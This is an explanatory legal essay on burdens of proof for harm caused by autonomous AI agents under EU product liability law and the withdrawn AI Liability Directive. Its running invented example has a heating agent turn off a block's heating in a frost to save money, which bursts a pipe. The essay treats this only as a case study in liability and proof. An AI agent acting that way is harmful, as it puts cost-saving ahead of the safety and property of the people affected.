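# Who Should Carry the Burden of Proof When an Autonomous Agent Causes Harm

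## What does a burden of proof decide, and why is it hard to meet against an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, changing settings or spending money, without a person approving each step. When an agent injures someone or ruins property, the person harmed can sue a firm for compensation, usually under tort law, which covers wrongs outside contract. Sometimes the evidence does not settle what happened. The burden of proof is the rule that fixes in advance which side loses in that case. It matters a good deal with agents because the firms that built or used the agent hold most of the evidence, and the person who sues (the claimant) may have little evidence except the damage.

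### The two burdens

"Burden of proof" covers two burdens. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence for a court to consider an issue. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing on an issue if the court is undecided. People easily confuse the two, and Michigan Courts' *Burdens of Proof/Persuasion and Production*, a guide for judges, begins with the US Supreme Court's remark that "burden of proof" is one of the "slipperiest" legal terms.

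In a jury trial, the burden of production and the burden of persuasion apply at different times. If the party with the burden of production offers too little evidence, the judge rules against that party and the jury never considers the issue. The amount needed is small. Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, collect formulas for it that range from a "scintilla of evidence" to evidence on which reasonable minds can disagree. The burden of persuasion matters only once all the evidence is in.

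Their worked example is a dispute over a contract. The claimant says that he made an offer and the defendant accepted it, so he must bring evidence of both and persuade the court of both. The defendant replies that she was insane when she accepted. The judge must treat her as sane unless she brings evidence of insanity. Even then, she still has to persuade the court, and if the evidence about her sanity is evenly balanced, she loses the point and the contract stands. In civil cases, claimants usually carry both burdens for the facts on which their claim rests, and defendants carry both for any legal exception they rely on.

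Prakken and Sartor also describe a "tactical" burden, which no rule imposes. It falls on a party who would lose if the trial stopped at that point, and who therefore has a practical reason to bring more evidence. A firm that faces a claimant with almost no evidence has no such reason, and can withhold its records unless a court orders it to hand them over (disclosure, or discovery in US courts).

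In English-speaking countries, a civil court must find the claimant's case "more likely than not", which lawyers commonly read as any probability above 50 percent. On that reading, a claimant recovers everything at 51 percent and nothing at 50. Continental European courts speak of conviction rather than probability. In Germany a claimant must provide "full proof", which Molitoris, Hütt and colleagues (2025) equate with proof beyond reasonable doubt in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, a guide for practising lawyers. Wright (2009), in *Proving Facts*, thinks the contrast is greatly overstated. He argues that judges in both traditions must believe that the event happened on the particular occasion, but don't need to be anywhere near certain. He may be right about the theory, but a claimant's lawyer in Germany would be wise to prepare for the stricter standard.

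Wright also notes that claimants in continental Europe generally have a much harder time getting evidence from the other side than claimants in the United States do, a difference that probably matters more in practice. Continental law partly compensates by shifting the burden of proof to the defendant more often, either openly or through presumptions.

A rebuttable presumption treats one fact as proved once the claimant has shown another, unless the other side disproves it. Some presumptions shift only the burden of production, as in civil cases under Rule 301 of the Idaho Supreme Court's *Idaho Rules of Evidence*. The opponent then needs just enough evidence for reasonable minds to conclude that the presumed fact is false, and the burden of persuasion stays with the party who had it originally. If the opponent offers no evidence, the court must take the fact as proved. A stronger kind of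 presumption also shifts the burden of persuasion to the opponent, so the opponent loses if the court cannot decide.

### What strict liability leaves to prove

A claimant usually has to prove fault or a defect, damage, and a causal link between them. Fault means failing to take the care the law requires. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

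Strict liability means liability without proof of fault, but the claimant must still prove that she suffered damage and that something for which the defendant is responsible caused it. In strict product liability, she must also prove that the product was defective. Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, though presumptions can help her establish the defect and the causal link. A manufacturer can therefore be liable despite having taken every possible care, but a claimant who cannot show that the product was defective may get nothing.

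Some strict liability rules go further and require proof only that a particular risk, such as running a dangerous machine, led to the harm. Even then, the technical question tends to come back. As Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues pointed out in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (2022), an operator who has paid the victim will very likely try to recover the money from its suppliers, and somebody then has to prove fault or defect.

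### A frost, a heating agent and a burst pipe

In an invented example, a letting company uses an agent to run the heating in its flats. It bought the agent from a vendor, which built it on an AI lab's model. The letting company is the deployer, the firm that uses the agent in its own business. The vendor and the lab are both developers. One night during a frost, the agent turns off the heating to save money. A pipe bursts, and the water ruins €40,000 worth of a tenant's belongings. The letting company deletes the agent's action logs after seven days, so the entries for that night are gone before the tenant's lawyer asks for them.

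The tenant knows only that the radiators were cold, a pipe burst and her things are ruined. She cannot tell from inside the flat whether the cause was the agent, a broken boiler or a caretaker's mistake.

| What the tenant needs to know | What it helps to prove | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent, rather than a person or a broken boiler, turned the heating off | Causal link | Letting company, until it deleted the log; possibly the vendor |
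| What the agent's instructions were, and whether they set a minimum temperature | Fault or defect | Letting company for its own settings; vendor for the built-in ones |
| What forecast and temperature readings the agent received | Fault or defect | Letting company; vendor |
| Whether a shutdown needed a person's approval, and whether anyone gave it | Fault | Letting company; vendor |
| Which versions of the agent and the model ran that night, and what has changed since | Defect, and whose | Vendor; lab |
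| How the agent and the model behaved in tests | Fault or defect | Vendor; lab |
| Whether the pipe was so worn that it would have burst anyway | Causal link | Letting company; its plumber |
| What the belongings were worth | Damage | Tenant |

She holds one of the eight items. The EU's legislators had this kind of imbalance in mind. The National Law Review quotes the directive's reasoning that manufacturers "have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person".

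A good log would contain several of the other seven items. A log is a stored record of what an agent was told, what it did, with which permissions and model version, and who approved it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists the contents as the prompts, outside material such as web pages, the model's reasoning trace (text it produces before acting), its planned actions, and the actions it took. Each entry should include the time and an identifier for the model or component involved, and firms should keep complete records by default.

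That covers what happened but not who authorized it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also calls for recording the chain of delegation at the moment of each action, the rule that allowed the action, and its approval status. These records go in storage that permits additions but not deletions, so an attacker who takes over the agent cannot erase them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) would have firms record every model update with its reason and approval, as well as their retention policy. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers build the logging, and deployers configure and protect it. Under that division, the vendor should have made a full record possible, and the letting company was responsible for the seven-day limit.

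This advice covers what firms should record, but the tenant has to sue with whatever records they actually kept. She cannot tell whether the vendor or the lab has a copy until one of them discloses it.

### Three robots from the Commission's research centre

Fernández Llorca and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked what an expert could establish if the defendant cooperated and handed over the documentation, training data and logs. They invented three accidents involving realistic machines, past the laboratory stage but not necessarily on sale, that could hurt bystanders without a person at the controls. They left out victims who had a contract with the firms and situations that insurance would cover, since either could spare the victim from proving fault or defect. Lawyers, engineers and social scientists agreed on the cases together, then examined the possible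 causes, the possible defendants and the route to compensation in each.

In the first, a street-cleaning robot runs into a baby stroller parked in front of an advertising banner of similar colours. The vision system may have taken the stroller for part of the banner. Vandals may have put stickers on the banner that confuse such systems, or a hacker may have got into the robot's controls. If the vision system did mistake the stroller for the banner, an update may have raised the confidence needed to count something as an obstacle, the supplier may have sent a fix late, the operator may have installed it late, or a supervisor in the control room may have been inattentive. An expert with the logs might establish that the stroller was missing from the robot's list of detected objects, that the raw sensor data looked normal and that the robot drove on. This could be enough for a provisional case,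 but it would not rule out that the stroller, left without its brake on, rolled into the robot.

In the second accident, a delivery drone fails to abort its landing when a child runs towards it. It hits the child and crashes into a parked car. How much the expert can find out depends heavily on how the engineers built the drone. If separate modules detect obstacles and plan the route, the expert can examine what passed between them. But a single model that turns raw sensor data straight into rotor speeds may have no intermediate stage that a person can read, leaving the expert with only correlations.

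The third is a school robot for autistic pupils that adapts to the children it meets. It strikes a child, or a child becomes dependent on it over months. Because the robot adapts, the defendants can argue that nobody could have foreseen the behaviour.

In all three cases the expert needs technical documentation and logs of inputs, outputs and internal states from the minutes around the accident, and must understand the whole system well enough to interpret them. Fernández Llorca and colleagues attribute the remaining difficulty to features of machine learning. Such systems learn statistical associations rather than causes, so they can fail when conditions drift away from the training data. Their inner workings are hard to explain, even for the people who built them. A tiny change in the input can abruptly change the output. Some systems also keep learning in use, though the team gives this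 less weight because safety regulators are unlikely to allow it where people could get hurt. The team concludes that the law should lighten the victim's burden.

The study is good evidence of where a claim can break down, but not of how often claims do, because the team invented the accidents, selected them to expose the difficulty, and assumed the worst case, in which the victim sues the supplier of an AI component. The tenant's position also differs from that of the victims in the study. She has a lease with one of the possible defendants, so she may also have a contract claim. Her agent, unlike the drone, works largely in words, so if the log had survived, her lawyer could have read in it that the agent turned the heating off at ten in the evening.

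### Finding the step that went wrong

Even readable logs can be hard to use because they are long. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that a run may contain hundreds of steps, and that a single early decision may introduce the error that makes the task fail. Tracing that error by hand is expensive and gives inconsistent results. An agent also may not stop with an error message, as ordinary software often does. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) warns of such silent failures and reports that even leading models were poor at identifying the faulty step on Who&When, a test of automated fault-finding. Newer tools do better by first working out the requirements a correct run must meet, then checking each step against them.

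Better tools will not remove the legal question, because engineers and courts are looking for different things. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failure step as the earliest one after which no possible continuation succeeds:

t\* = min { t : Ω(T≤t ⊕ T′) = 0 for every feasible continuation T′ }

Here T≤t is the run up to step t, ⊕ joins a continuation to it, and Ω is 0 when the whole run fails. In the flat, if the agent turns the heating off at ten and could still save the pipe by turning it back on at midnight, the failure step comes later, when the pipe can no longer be saved. A court would care more about ten o'clock, or about the day somebody gave the agent power to shut off the heating with no minimum temperature.

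An expert might instead rerun the agent with that night's instructions and forecast. If the agent leaves the heating on in seven runs out of ten, the vendor will cite those runs, although they don't show that it did so during the frost. Fernández Llorca and colleagues expected their robot's behavior to vary too, since it might have avoided the stroller in slightly different light. If the vendor or the lab has since updated its software, the expert is testing a different product.

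The burden is also harder to meet when several firms are involved. Suppose the court is sure that exactly one of the three was responsible and thinks each equally likely. The probability that any particular firm was responsible is one third, and the ordinary standard requires more than one half, so the tenant loses against all three. Some legal systems have special rules for this situation. Without one, each added supplier can make her position worse even when the total evidence of wrongdoing stays the same.

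### Do courts need to open the black box?

Courts can judge an AI agent by its conduct even if its workings are opaque (the "black box" problem), just as they have always judged drivers, surgeons and caretakers by what they did, without looking inside anyone's head. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from the circumstances without the underlying data. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants US courts to build this kind of inference into negligence law. A claimant could put her case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless if the model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or plainly fell short of the safe performance people may expect.

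The reply seems right about opacity itself. No competent caretaker shuts off the heating in a block of flats during a hard frost, and a court can see this without knowing which of the model's internal parameters produced the command. A negligence case is in any event about people's conduct. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who also spoke to Axios, expects that claimants will have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. The evidence for that is in test reports and emails rather than inside a model.

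But Lior's inference starts from an act that somebody saw, and nobody saw the agent turn off the heating. The log that would have shown it is gone, though a court may in some circumstances hold that against the company. The red light also points to a particular car, whereas a cold radiator is equally consistent with a careless setting by the letting company, a bad design by the vendor and a flaw in the lab's model. No theory about black boxes helps establish whether the pipe would have burst anyway, which is a question for a plumber.

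A human caretaker who had turned off the heating could answer questions in court. An agent could also give an explanation, but it would be new text generated after the event, possibly by a newer version of the model. Without the log, the tenant's expert would have nothing to check it against.

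## What must a claimant prove under the EU's new product liability rules?

The tenant could sue the vendor that built the agent under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, the revised directive leaves the burden of proof with her (Article 10(1)), but it gives claimants more help in meeting it. A court can order the vendor to hand over evidence, and in certain circumstances it must presume the defect, the causal link or both.

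### Which losses and which products count

Only natural persons, not companies, have a right to compensation, although an insurer that has paid the victim can take over the claim. Article 6 covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data with any professional use. If a faulty agent floods a designer's flat and ruins a laptop she uses for both work and films, she can claim for the laptop but not for her clients' files. She can also claim for lost family photographs, though probably not if she can restore them from a backup for free.

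The directive does not cover pure financial loss. An agent that books the wrong flights or pays a fraudster can cost its user thousands of euros without injuring anyone or damaging any object or file. The user would then have to sue in contract or under other national law. Agents often work with messages, money and accounts, so the directive probably does not cover a large part of the harm they can do.

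Under these limits, if a defective product causes a road accident, the owner of a private car can use the product liability rules, but the owner of a delivery van used only for business cannot. Wagner (2026), a Berlin law professor, calls this result absurd in his written opinion for the German parliament, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme des Sachverständigen Prof. Dr. Gerhard Wagner*.

Information is not a product either. Wagner concludes that a patient who falls ill after following a chatbot's grossly wrong medical advice has no claim under these rules. He supports the exclusion because a product safety test is badly suited to weighing freedom of information against other basic rights. The boundary could be hard to draw for agents. Software counts as a product even if the supplier runs it in the cloud, and the agent in the flat controlled the heating directly. If the agent had only advised a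 caretaker to turn the heating off, the vendor would argue that it had supplied information rather than a product.

The product must also have been placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The directive's original wording was "after 9 December", but the 1985 directive continued to apply only to products marketed before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* sets out the new wording, which the EU published on 7 May 2026.

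A fixed start date is hard to apply to software that changes every month. An agent that the letting company installed in November 2026 starts out under the old rules. But according to the recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles, a substantially modified product counts as a new one, and an update or an AI system's continued learning can be such a modification. If product safety law sets no threshold of its own, the change must meet two conditions. It must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or raise the risk. Replacing the model inside an agent might qualify. A vendor that wanted to stay under the old rules would then have to argue that its new model made little difference, which may contradict its advertising.

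### Getting the evidence

Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The directive does not define plausibility, but the standard must be lower than proof of the claim, or disclosure would come too late to help her prove it.

Under Recital 42, a disclosure order can cover documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying the evidence it holds. The court can also require the defendant to present evidence in an easily understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. A vendor that gives a tenant's lawyer forty million lines of raw logs may therefore have to sort them.

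The disclosure duty is a considerable change for several countries. According to Mondaq's *New Product Liability Directive*, German civil procedure has generally had no duty of disclosure on this scale. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of all 27 member states, notes that Belgium's government accepts that the duty goes beyond its existing rules. The firm warns companies that many member states do not protect communications with in-house lawyers from disclosure.

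The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and the recitals rule out vague searches for irrelevant material. To protect trade secrets, a judge can restrict who sees a document, admit only a few people to a hearing or release a redacted copy. The defendant can also obtain evidence from the claimant if it shows that it needs the evidence to answer the claim.

Article 9 is less useful when several firms hold the evidence. It covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. National law governs disclosure by third parties and disclosure before a lawsuit starts. If the tenant sues only the vendor, she cannot use Article 9 to get the letting company's settings.

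### What a court must presume

After disclosure, the claimant still has to prove her case to the national standard of proof, which in Germany means full proof. Article 10 relieves her of part of that burden in five situations.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court must presume |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Defect |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered | Defect |
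| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | Defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

To give firms a reason to disclose evidence, the legislators had courts presume that a product is defective if the vendor withholds evidence such as test reports. The claimant still has to establish that the defect caused the harm. It is harder to say whether the same presumption applies to a log that the vendor never made, but the answer depends partly on whether the law required one.

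The new rules contradict themselves on breaches of safety law, as Wagner pointed out to the German parliament. Under Article 7, a product that lacks the safety required by law is defective, but under Article 10 a court only presumes that it is defective, and the manufacturer can rebut that presumption. Suppose an agent lacks a mandatory security feature and the vendor offers to prove that it was just as safe without it. The offer is irrelevant under Article 7, but the court has to consider it under Article 10. The German bill copied the contradiction, and Wagner thinks that only the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can resolve it.

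Courts presume that a product is defective when it obviously malfunctions. The legislators' example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. They saw no point in making the victim prove a defect that nobody seriously disputes. But the claimant must still show that the malfunction caused the damage, so the presumption is of little use to someone who cannot establish what the agent did.

A claimant can also prove the defect directly, by showing that the product was less safe than the public at large is entitled to expect. The court considers foreseeable use, including foreseeable carelessness, along with connected products and any ability to keep learning. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm, which weakens the argument that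 nobody told the agent to do it. A later update does not by itself prove that the previous version was defective, so the tenant could not win merely by showing that the vendor added a minimum temperature the week after the frost.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that kind of defect, judging mainly by similar cases. There will be few similar cases for new kinds of agent, but their physical effects may still be familiar, such as pipes freezing and bursting in an unheated building.

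### Pacemakers and a vaccine

The Court of Justice had already eased the claimant's task under the 1985 directive. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the manufacturer had found that a component in some of its pacemakers could deteriorate and drain the battery early, and that a switch in some of its implanted defibrillators could stick. German health insurers sued to recover the cost of operations to replace the devices, without showing that the particular devices removed were faulty. The Court held that when products of the same group or production series have a potential defect, a judge can classify one of them as defective without proof that it had the fault. It relied on the very high level of safety that patients may expect of such devices.

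Recital 30 now contains a similar rule for products from the same series as one "already proven to be defective". This could matter a lot for software, because every copy of a version starts out the same. If one claimant proves that version 4.2 of an agent turns off the heating in a frost, other users of version 4.2 can cite her case. The vendor would reply that the agent's behaviour depends on its settings and instructions, which differ between buildings. It could add that the recital presents the rule as a response to especially dangerous products, such as life-sustaining medical devices, and that a heating agent may not be one of them.

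*Sanofi Pasteur* (2017) concerned a Frenchman who developed multiple sclerosis soon after a course of hepatitis B vaccine. Medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link. The claimants relied on the timing, his earlier good health, the lack of any family history of the disease and reports of similar cases. The Court held that national judges could infer a defect and a causal link from such evidence if it was serious, specific and consistent. But they could not treat a fixed list of facts as automatic proof of causation, because that would in effect reverse the burden of proof.

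The new directive goes further than either judgment because Article 10 requires courts to make a presumption, while the judgments only allowed them to draw an inference. Its drafting still reflects the caution in *Sanofi Pasteur*, since terms such as "likely" and "excessive difficulties" leave the judge to weigh the circumstances of each case.

### "Excessive difficulties" and "likely"

These terms come from Article 10(4), which will probably matter more for AI agents than the rest of the article. Courts should assess difficulty case by case under Recital 48. Relevant factors include the complexity of the product, of the technology (such as machine learning), of the data the claimant would have to analyse, and of the causal link. A link is complex if proving it would mean explaining an AI system's inner workings. The claimant has to argue that her difficulties are excessive, but she does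 not have to prove it or explain which features of the AI system cause them, because she would need an expert to do so.

An AI agent will usually count as complex, but that alone should not be enough to show excessive difficulty. If the vendor discloses a log showing that the agent turned off the heating at ten in the evening, a claimant can prove what it did even though nobody can explain the model. Other causes of difficulty may also count, because the article covers excessive difficulties "in particular" from technical or scientific complexity. A claimant's lawyer would try to include a deleted log among them.

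The claimant must then show that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of the damage, depending on which she cannot prove. The directive gives no percentage. Recital 48 contrasts "likely" with the usual national standard, which "often calls for a high degree of probability". The relief could therefore be large in Germany, but in Ireland, where civil courts already decide on the balance of probabilities, there may be none. If "likely" means more than 50 percent, an Irish claimant who meets that test has already met the ordinary standard. If it means less, a court might have to presume a defect that it thinks probably does not exist. The drafters' objection to high standards suggests that they had continental courts in mind, so "more likely than not" seems the better reading.

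The defendant can contest every element, including the claim of excessive difficulty, and under Article 10(5) it can rebut any presumption. The article does not specify how much evidence a rebuttal requires. A vendor would be far better off if it only had to raise a doubt than if it had to prove the opposite. Hungary's new law appears to require the defendant to prove the opposite. The *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*, a review of central and south-eastern Europe by the law firm Wolf Theiss, describes defect and causation in Hungary as presumed "unless proven otherwise".

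### What the manufacturer can prove in its defence

Even if the claimant proves her case, the manufacturer is not liable if it proves one of the exemptions in Article 11. It can show that it did not put the product on the market, or that the defect results from complying with legal requirements. A component maker, such as an AI lab, can show that the defect results from the finished product's design or from instructions it received from that product's manufacturer.

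A manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. This defence can protect the maker of a toaster, but it is little use for most agents because it does not cover defects caused by software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. If an agent is safe in January and the manufacturer issues a faulty update in February, the manufacturer is responsible for that update. The directive does not oblige anyone to keep issuing updates, but a manufacturer that could have supplied a necessary one and did not may be liable for the resulting harm.

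The state-of-knowledge defence applies to defects that nobody could have discovered. Under Recital 52, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, regardless of what the manufacturer's own engineers knew, and the relevant period includes any time the product remains under the manufacturer's control. If researchers publish a weakness in March, a vendor that still controls its agent in April will struggle to argue that the weakness was undiscoverable.

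Wagner reports that no German manufacturer is known to have succeeded with this defence in forty years. German courts reject it for manufacturing faults. It adds little for design faults, because courts already judge a design by the safety technology available when the product went on the market. An AI vendor would have to prove that the weakness itself was undiscoverable, not just that nobody could have predicted what its model would do on a particular night. The vendor could have looked for the weakness with little effort by simulating a few hundred frosts.

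Member states have some freedom over how far to allow the defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

A third party's contribution to the damage, such as a hacker's, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The manufacturer may owe less if the victim was at fault, for instance by neglecting to install an update that would have prevented the harm.

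### National versions

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and several look certain to be late. In late November, Wolf Theiss listed Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia as finished, while Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Poland and Romania still had only drafts or bills. Lithuania passed its law in June. The German parliament passed its law in October, and it applies from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Around August, Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

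Delay matters because a directive binds member states and does not by itself create duties between private parties. A claimant in a country that misses the deadline cannot rely directly on Article 10 against a vendor, although judges there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. Bulgaria's draft law would apply retroactively if parliament adopts it after the deadline.

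The national drafts differ, although Article 3 forbids member states to be stricter or more lenient than the directive unless the directive allows it. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could let more claimants use the presumption. Denmark wants to keep its own rule that, once a claimant has proved defect, damage and causal link, a distributor must prove that it did not make the product dangerous. According to Wolf Theiss, Poland's draft says that a court "may" treat a fact as established if proof is excessively difficult, where the directive says "shall". The Court of Justice will probably have to decide which of these differences are lawful.

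### Are the presumptions too generous?

German industry has objected to the reform since the debate on the national bill began. BDI's *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026), the industry federation's entry in the German lobbying register, welcomes the absence of extra national burdens but calls the extension to software problematic. Wagner answers that such complaints belonged in the Brussels negotiations, since Germany has to implement the directive and cannot correct it. This answer does not address whether the rules are good.

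Because the thresholds are vague, neither a vendor deciding how thoroughly to test an agent nor a claimant deciding whether to sue can know what a court will find plausible, excessively difficult or likely. Precise thresholds would have problems too. A list of facts that always proved causation would repeat what the Court rejected in *Sanofi Pasteur*, and a numerical probability would be hard to apply to evidence that is rarely numerical. The directive requires member states to publish final appeal judgments and the Commission to collect them in a public database, so courts may converge on how to apply the thresholds. This will take years, because the rules cover only new products and the first disputes over them still have to go through the courts.

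A more serious worry is that presumptions can build on each other. Suppose a court thinks there is a 60 percent chance that an agent was defective and, if it was, a 60 percent chance that the defect caused the damage. Each step is likely, but the chance that both are true is much lower:

0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

If the court presumes both defect and causation, the vendor pays for damage that a defect in its product probably did not cause. A court could avoid this result by reading Article 10(4) literally. The article requires a likely causal link between the defect and the damage, and there can be no such link without a defect. On this reading, a judge would look at the 36 percent chance that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, and would refuse to presume causation. A judge who assumes the defect first would look at the 60 percent chance that the defect caused the damage,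 and would presume causation. The directive does not settle which approach is right, but the literal one seems fairer to defendants and still helps claimants on each point.

Presumptions can also combine when a vendor withholds evidence. The court presumes a defect, and might then presume that it caused the damage because the damage is typical of that defect. Article 10(3) requires a defect that has been "established", and it is unclear whether a presumed one qualifies. According to Wolf Theiss, it does under the Polish draft. But if the vendor withheld its test reports, the court may presume a defect without knowing what was wrong with the agent. It then cannot tell what damage would be typical unless it accepts the claimant's account of the defect. A vendor that deliberately hid the reports could hardly object to that, but it would be harsh on one that lost an argument over the scope of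 a disclosure order.

A vendor may regard the trade secrets in its agent's built-in instructions and test methods as its most valuable property. But the claimant is a private individual and seldom a competitor, and the court can restrict who reads the documents. She may face the greater risk, because redaction could remove the crucial line about minimum temperatures from the instructions. Wagner calls for an in camera procedure in Germany, in which a court examines confidential evidence behind closed doors. Even with good protection, some firms may accept a presumed defect in a €40,000 case rather than reveal how their agent works.

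### The tenant against the vendor

Suppose the flat is in Germany, the vendor launched the agent there in January 2027 and the frost came in February. The tenant's belongings were private property, so her loss qualifies. She has photographs of the burst pipe, the weather records, a hallway notice that an AI agent runs the heating, and a neighbour who remembers that every radiator in the building went cold at about the same time. This evidence should make her claim plausible. The vendor would then have to disclose relevant evidence such as the agent's built-in instructions, test results and version history, and any copy of the log that the vendor kept.

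The test results could decide the case. If they show that the agent, when told to save money, turned off the heating in three of ten simulated frosts, the claimant can prove a defect without knowing what happened on the night, because the public does not expect a heating system to turn itself off in a frost. A burst pipe is typical of such a defect, so the court must presume the causal link. To rebut the presumption, the vendor needs evidence that the agent left the heating on, that the boiler failed or that the pipe would have burst anyway. The letting company has deleted the record of what the agent did, which makes the first hard to show, but the vendor might still win with a plumber's evidence about the boiler or the pipe.

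Her position is weaker if the vendor never simulated a frost, or if the agent passed every test. She would then argue that the machine learning and the missing log make proof excessively difficult, and try to show that a defect is likely. If a heating engineer found the boiler working the next morning, a court could well think it likely that the agent turned the heating off. That would not show that the agent was defective, because the letting company might have instructed it to shut everything down at night whatever the weather.

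The tenant could answer that the vendor could easily foresee a landlord trying to save money on heating, and that a safe product would refuse such an instruction in a hard frost, or at least check with a person first. The argument is strong if the agent accepted the instruction without objection, but much weaker if the letting company had to override a safeguard to give it. The vendor may have a record of the override. If not, the evidence is in the letting company's settings, which the company does not have to disclose under Article 9 because it is not a party to the lawsuit.

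## What must a claimant prove against a European deployer now that the AI Liability Directive is withdrawn?

The letting company used the heating agent but did not make it. The revised Product Liability Directive applies mainly to manufacturers and, in some cases, importers and sellers. It covers a deployer only in unusual situations, such as when the firm substantially modifies the agent and then supplies it to others. A claimant who blames the way a firm used an agent has to sue under national law and, unless the claim is in contract, usually has to prove fault.

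The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), proposal COM(2022) 496, would have eased the burden of proof in fault claims across all member states. It would have covered claims by companies as well as individuals for any damage that national law compensates, so it could have helped many victims whom the product rules leave out. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, and some members of the European Parliament (MEPs) now want it back.

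### Evidence from a firm that nobody has sued yet

Article 3 dealt with disclosure, but only for "high-risk" systems. This is a category in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, and it includes systems used in hiring and safety components in critical infrastructure. Someone considering a lawsuit could have asked a court to order the developer or the deployer to disclose evidence about a particular high-risk system. She first had to ask the firm and be refused, and her claim had to be plausible, as under the product rules. (The 2022 text calls deployers "users". An updated version, which the Council of the EU (2024) circulated to governments, calls them deployers.)

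Once she had sued, the court could also have ordered disclosure by a firm that was not a defendant, provided she had made all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant. The product rules offer neither option. In *AI Liability*, an assessment for the German think tank cep, Kullas and Harta (2024) welcomed early disclosure because it would help a victim find out whom to sue and whether the case was worth bringing.

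Under the withdrawn directive, if a defendant disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence, the court would have had to presume the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove, unless the defendant rebutted the presumption. Refusing a victim's request before the lawsuit would not have triggered the presumption. Only someone who had already sued could have asked for a preservation order, which would usually have been too late to save a log that is deleted after seven days.

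The Commission limited Article 3 to high-risk systems because the AI Act requires firms to document those systems, and it did not want to impose similar paperwork on everyone else. Kullas and Harta suggested extending the article to all AI systems, since evidence about other systems is just as hard to obtain. Their argument seems better, because a court can order a firm to hand over the records it has without requiring it to create more.

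### The link between the fault and the output

A fault claim involving an agent has two causal links:

fault → output → damage

The output is whatever the AI system produces, such as a command to shut down the boiler. Failing to produce an output, such as a command to turn the boiler back on, also counts. Article 4 would have required courts to presume the link between the fault and the output. The claimant would still have had to prove everything else, except a fault presumed under Article 3.

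| Element of the claim | Position under the 2022 proposal |
|---|---|
| The firm breached a duty of care directly intended to prevent this kind of damage | Claimant proves it, unless the firm disobeyed a court order for the evidence |
| The breach led to the agent's output | Presumed, if it is reasonably likely that the breach influenced the output |
| The output caused the damage | Claimant proves it |
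| The amount of the damage | Claimant proves it |

In the recitals' example, a fault would probably qualify if a firm had a duty to keep a system within a certain area, failed to do so, and the damage happened outside that area. Failing to register the system with an authority would not qualify, because that failure is unlikely to have influenced what the system did.

The presumption covered only what happens inside the model. The proposal left national definitions of fault and standards of proof unchanged. The Commission chose not to reverse the burden of proof, a change businesses had opposed in its consultation. It planned to review after five years whether to add strict liability and compulsory insurance for some AI systems.

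In the Council of the EU's *AI Liability Directive* (2024), a collection of comments from 14 governments, Belgium objected that the proposed rules were too complicated for what victims would gain from them. It thought a presumption about the link between the AI system's output and the damage would have been more useful. Czechia could not see why a claimant had to prove that link to benefit from a presumption about the link between the defendant's fault and the output.

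### Special rules for deployers, ordinary systems and private users

For high-risk systems, Article 4 specified which breaches counted. A claimant suing a developer had to prove that it had breached the AI Act's requirements on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or corrective action. A claimant suing a deployer could prove that the deployer had not followed the instructions for using or monitoring the system, had not suspended the system when it should have, or had fed it data irrelevant to its purpose. According to the recitals, a deployer could also be at fault for breaching other duties in EU or national law.

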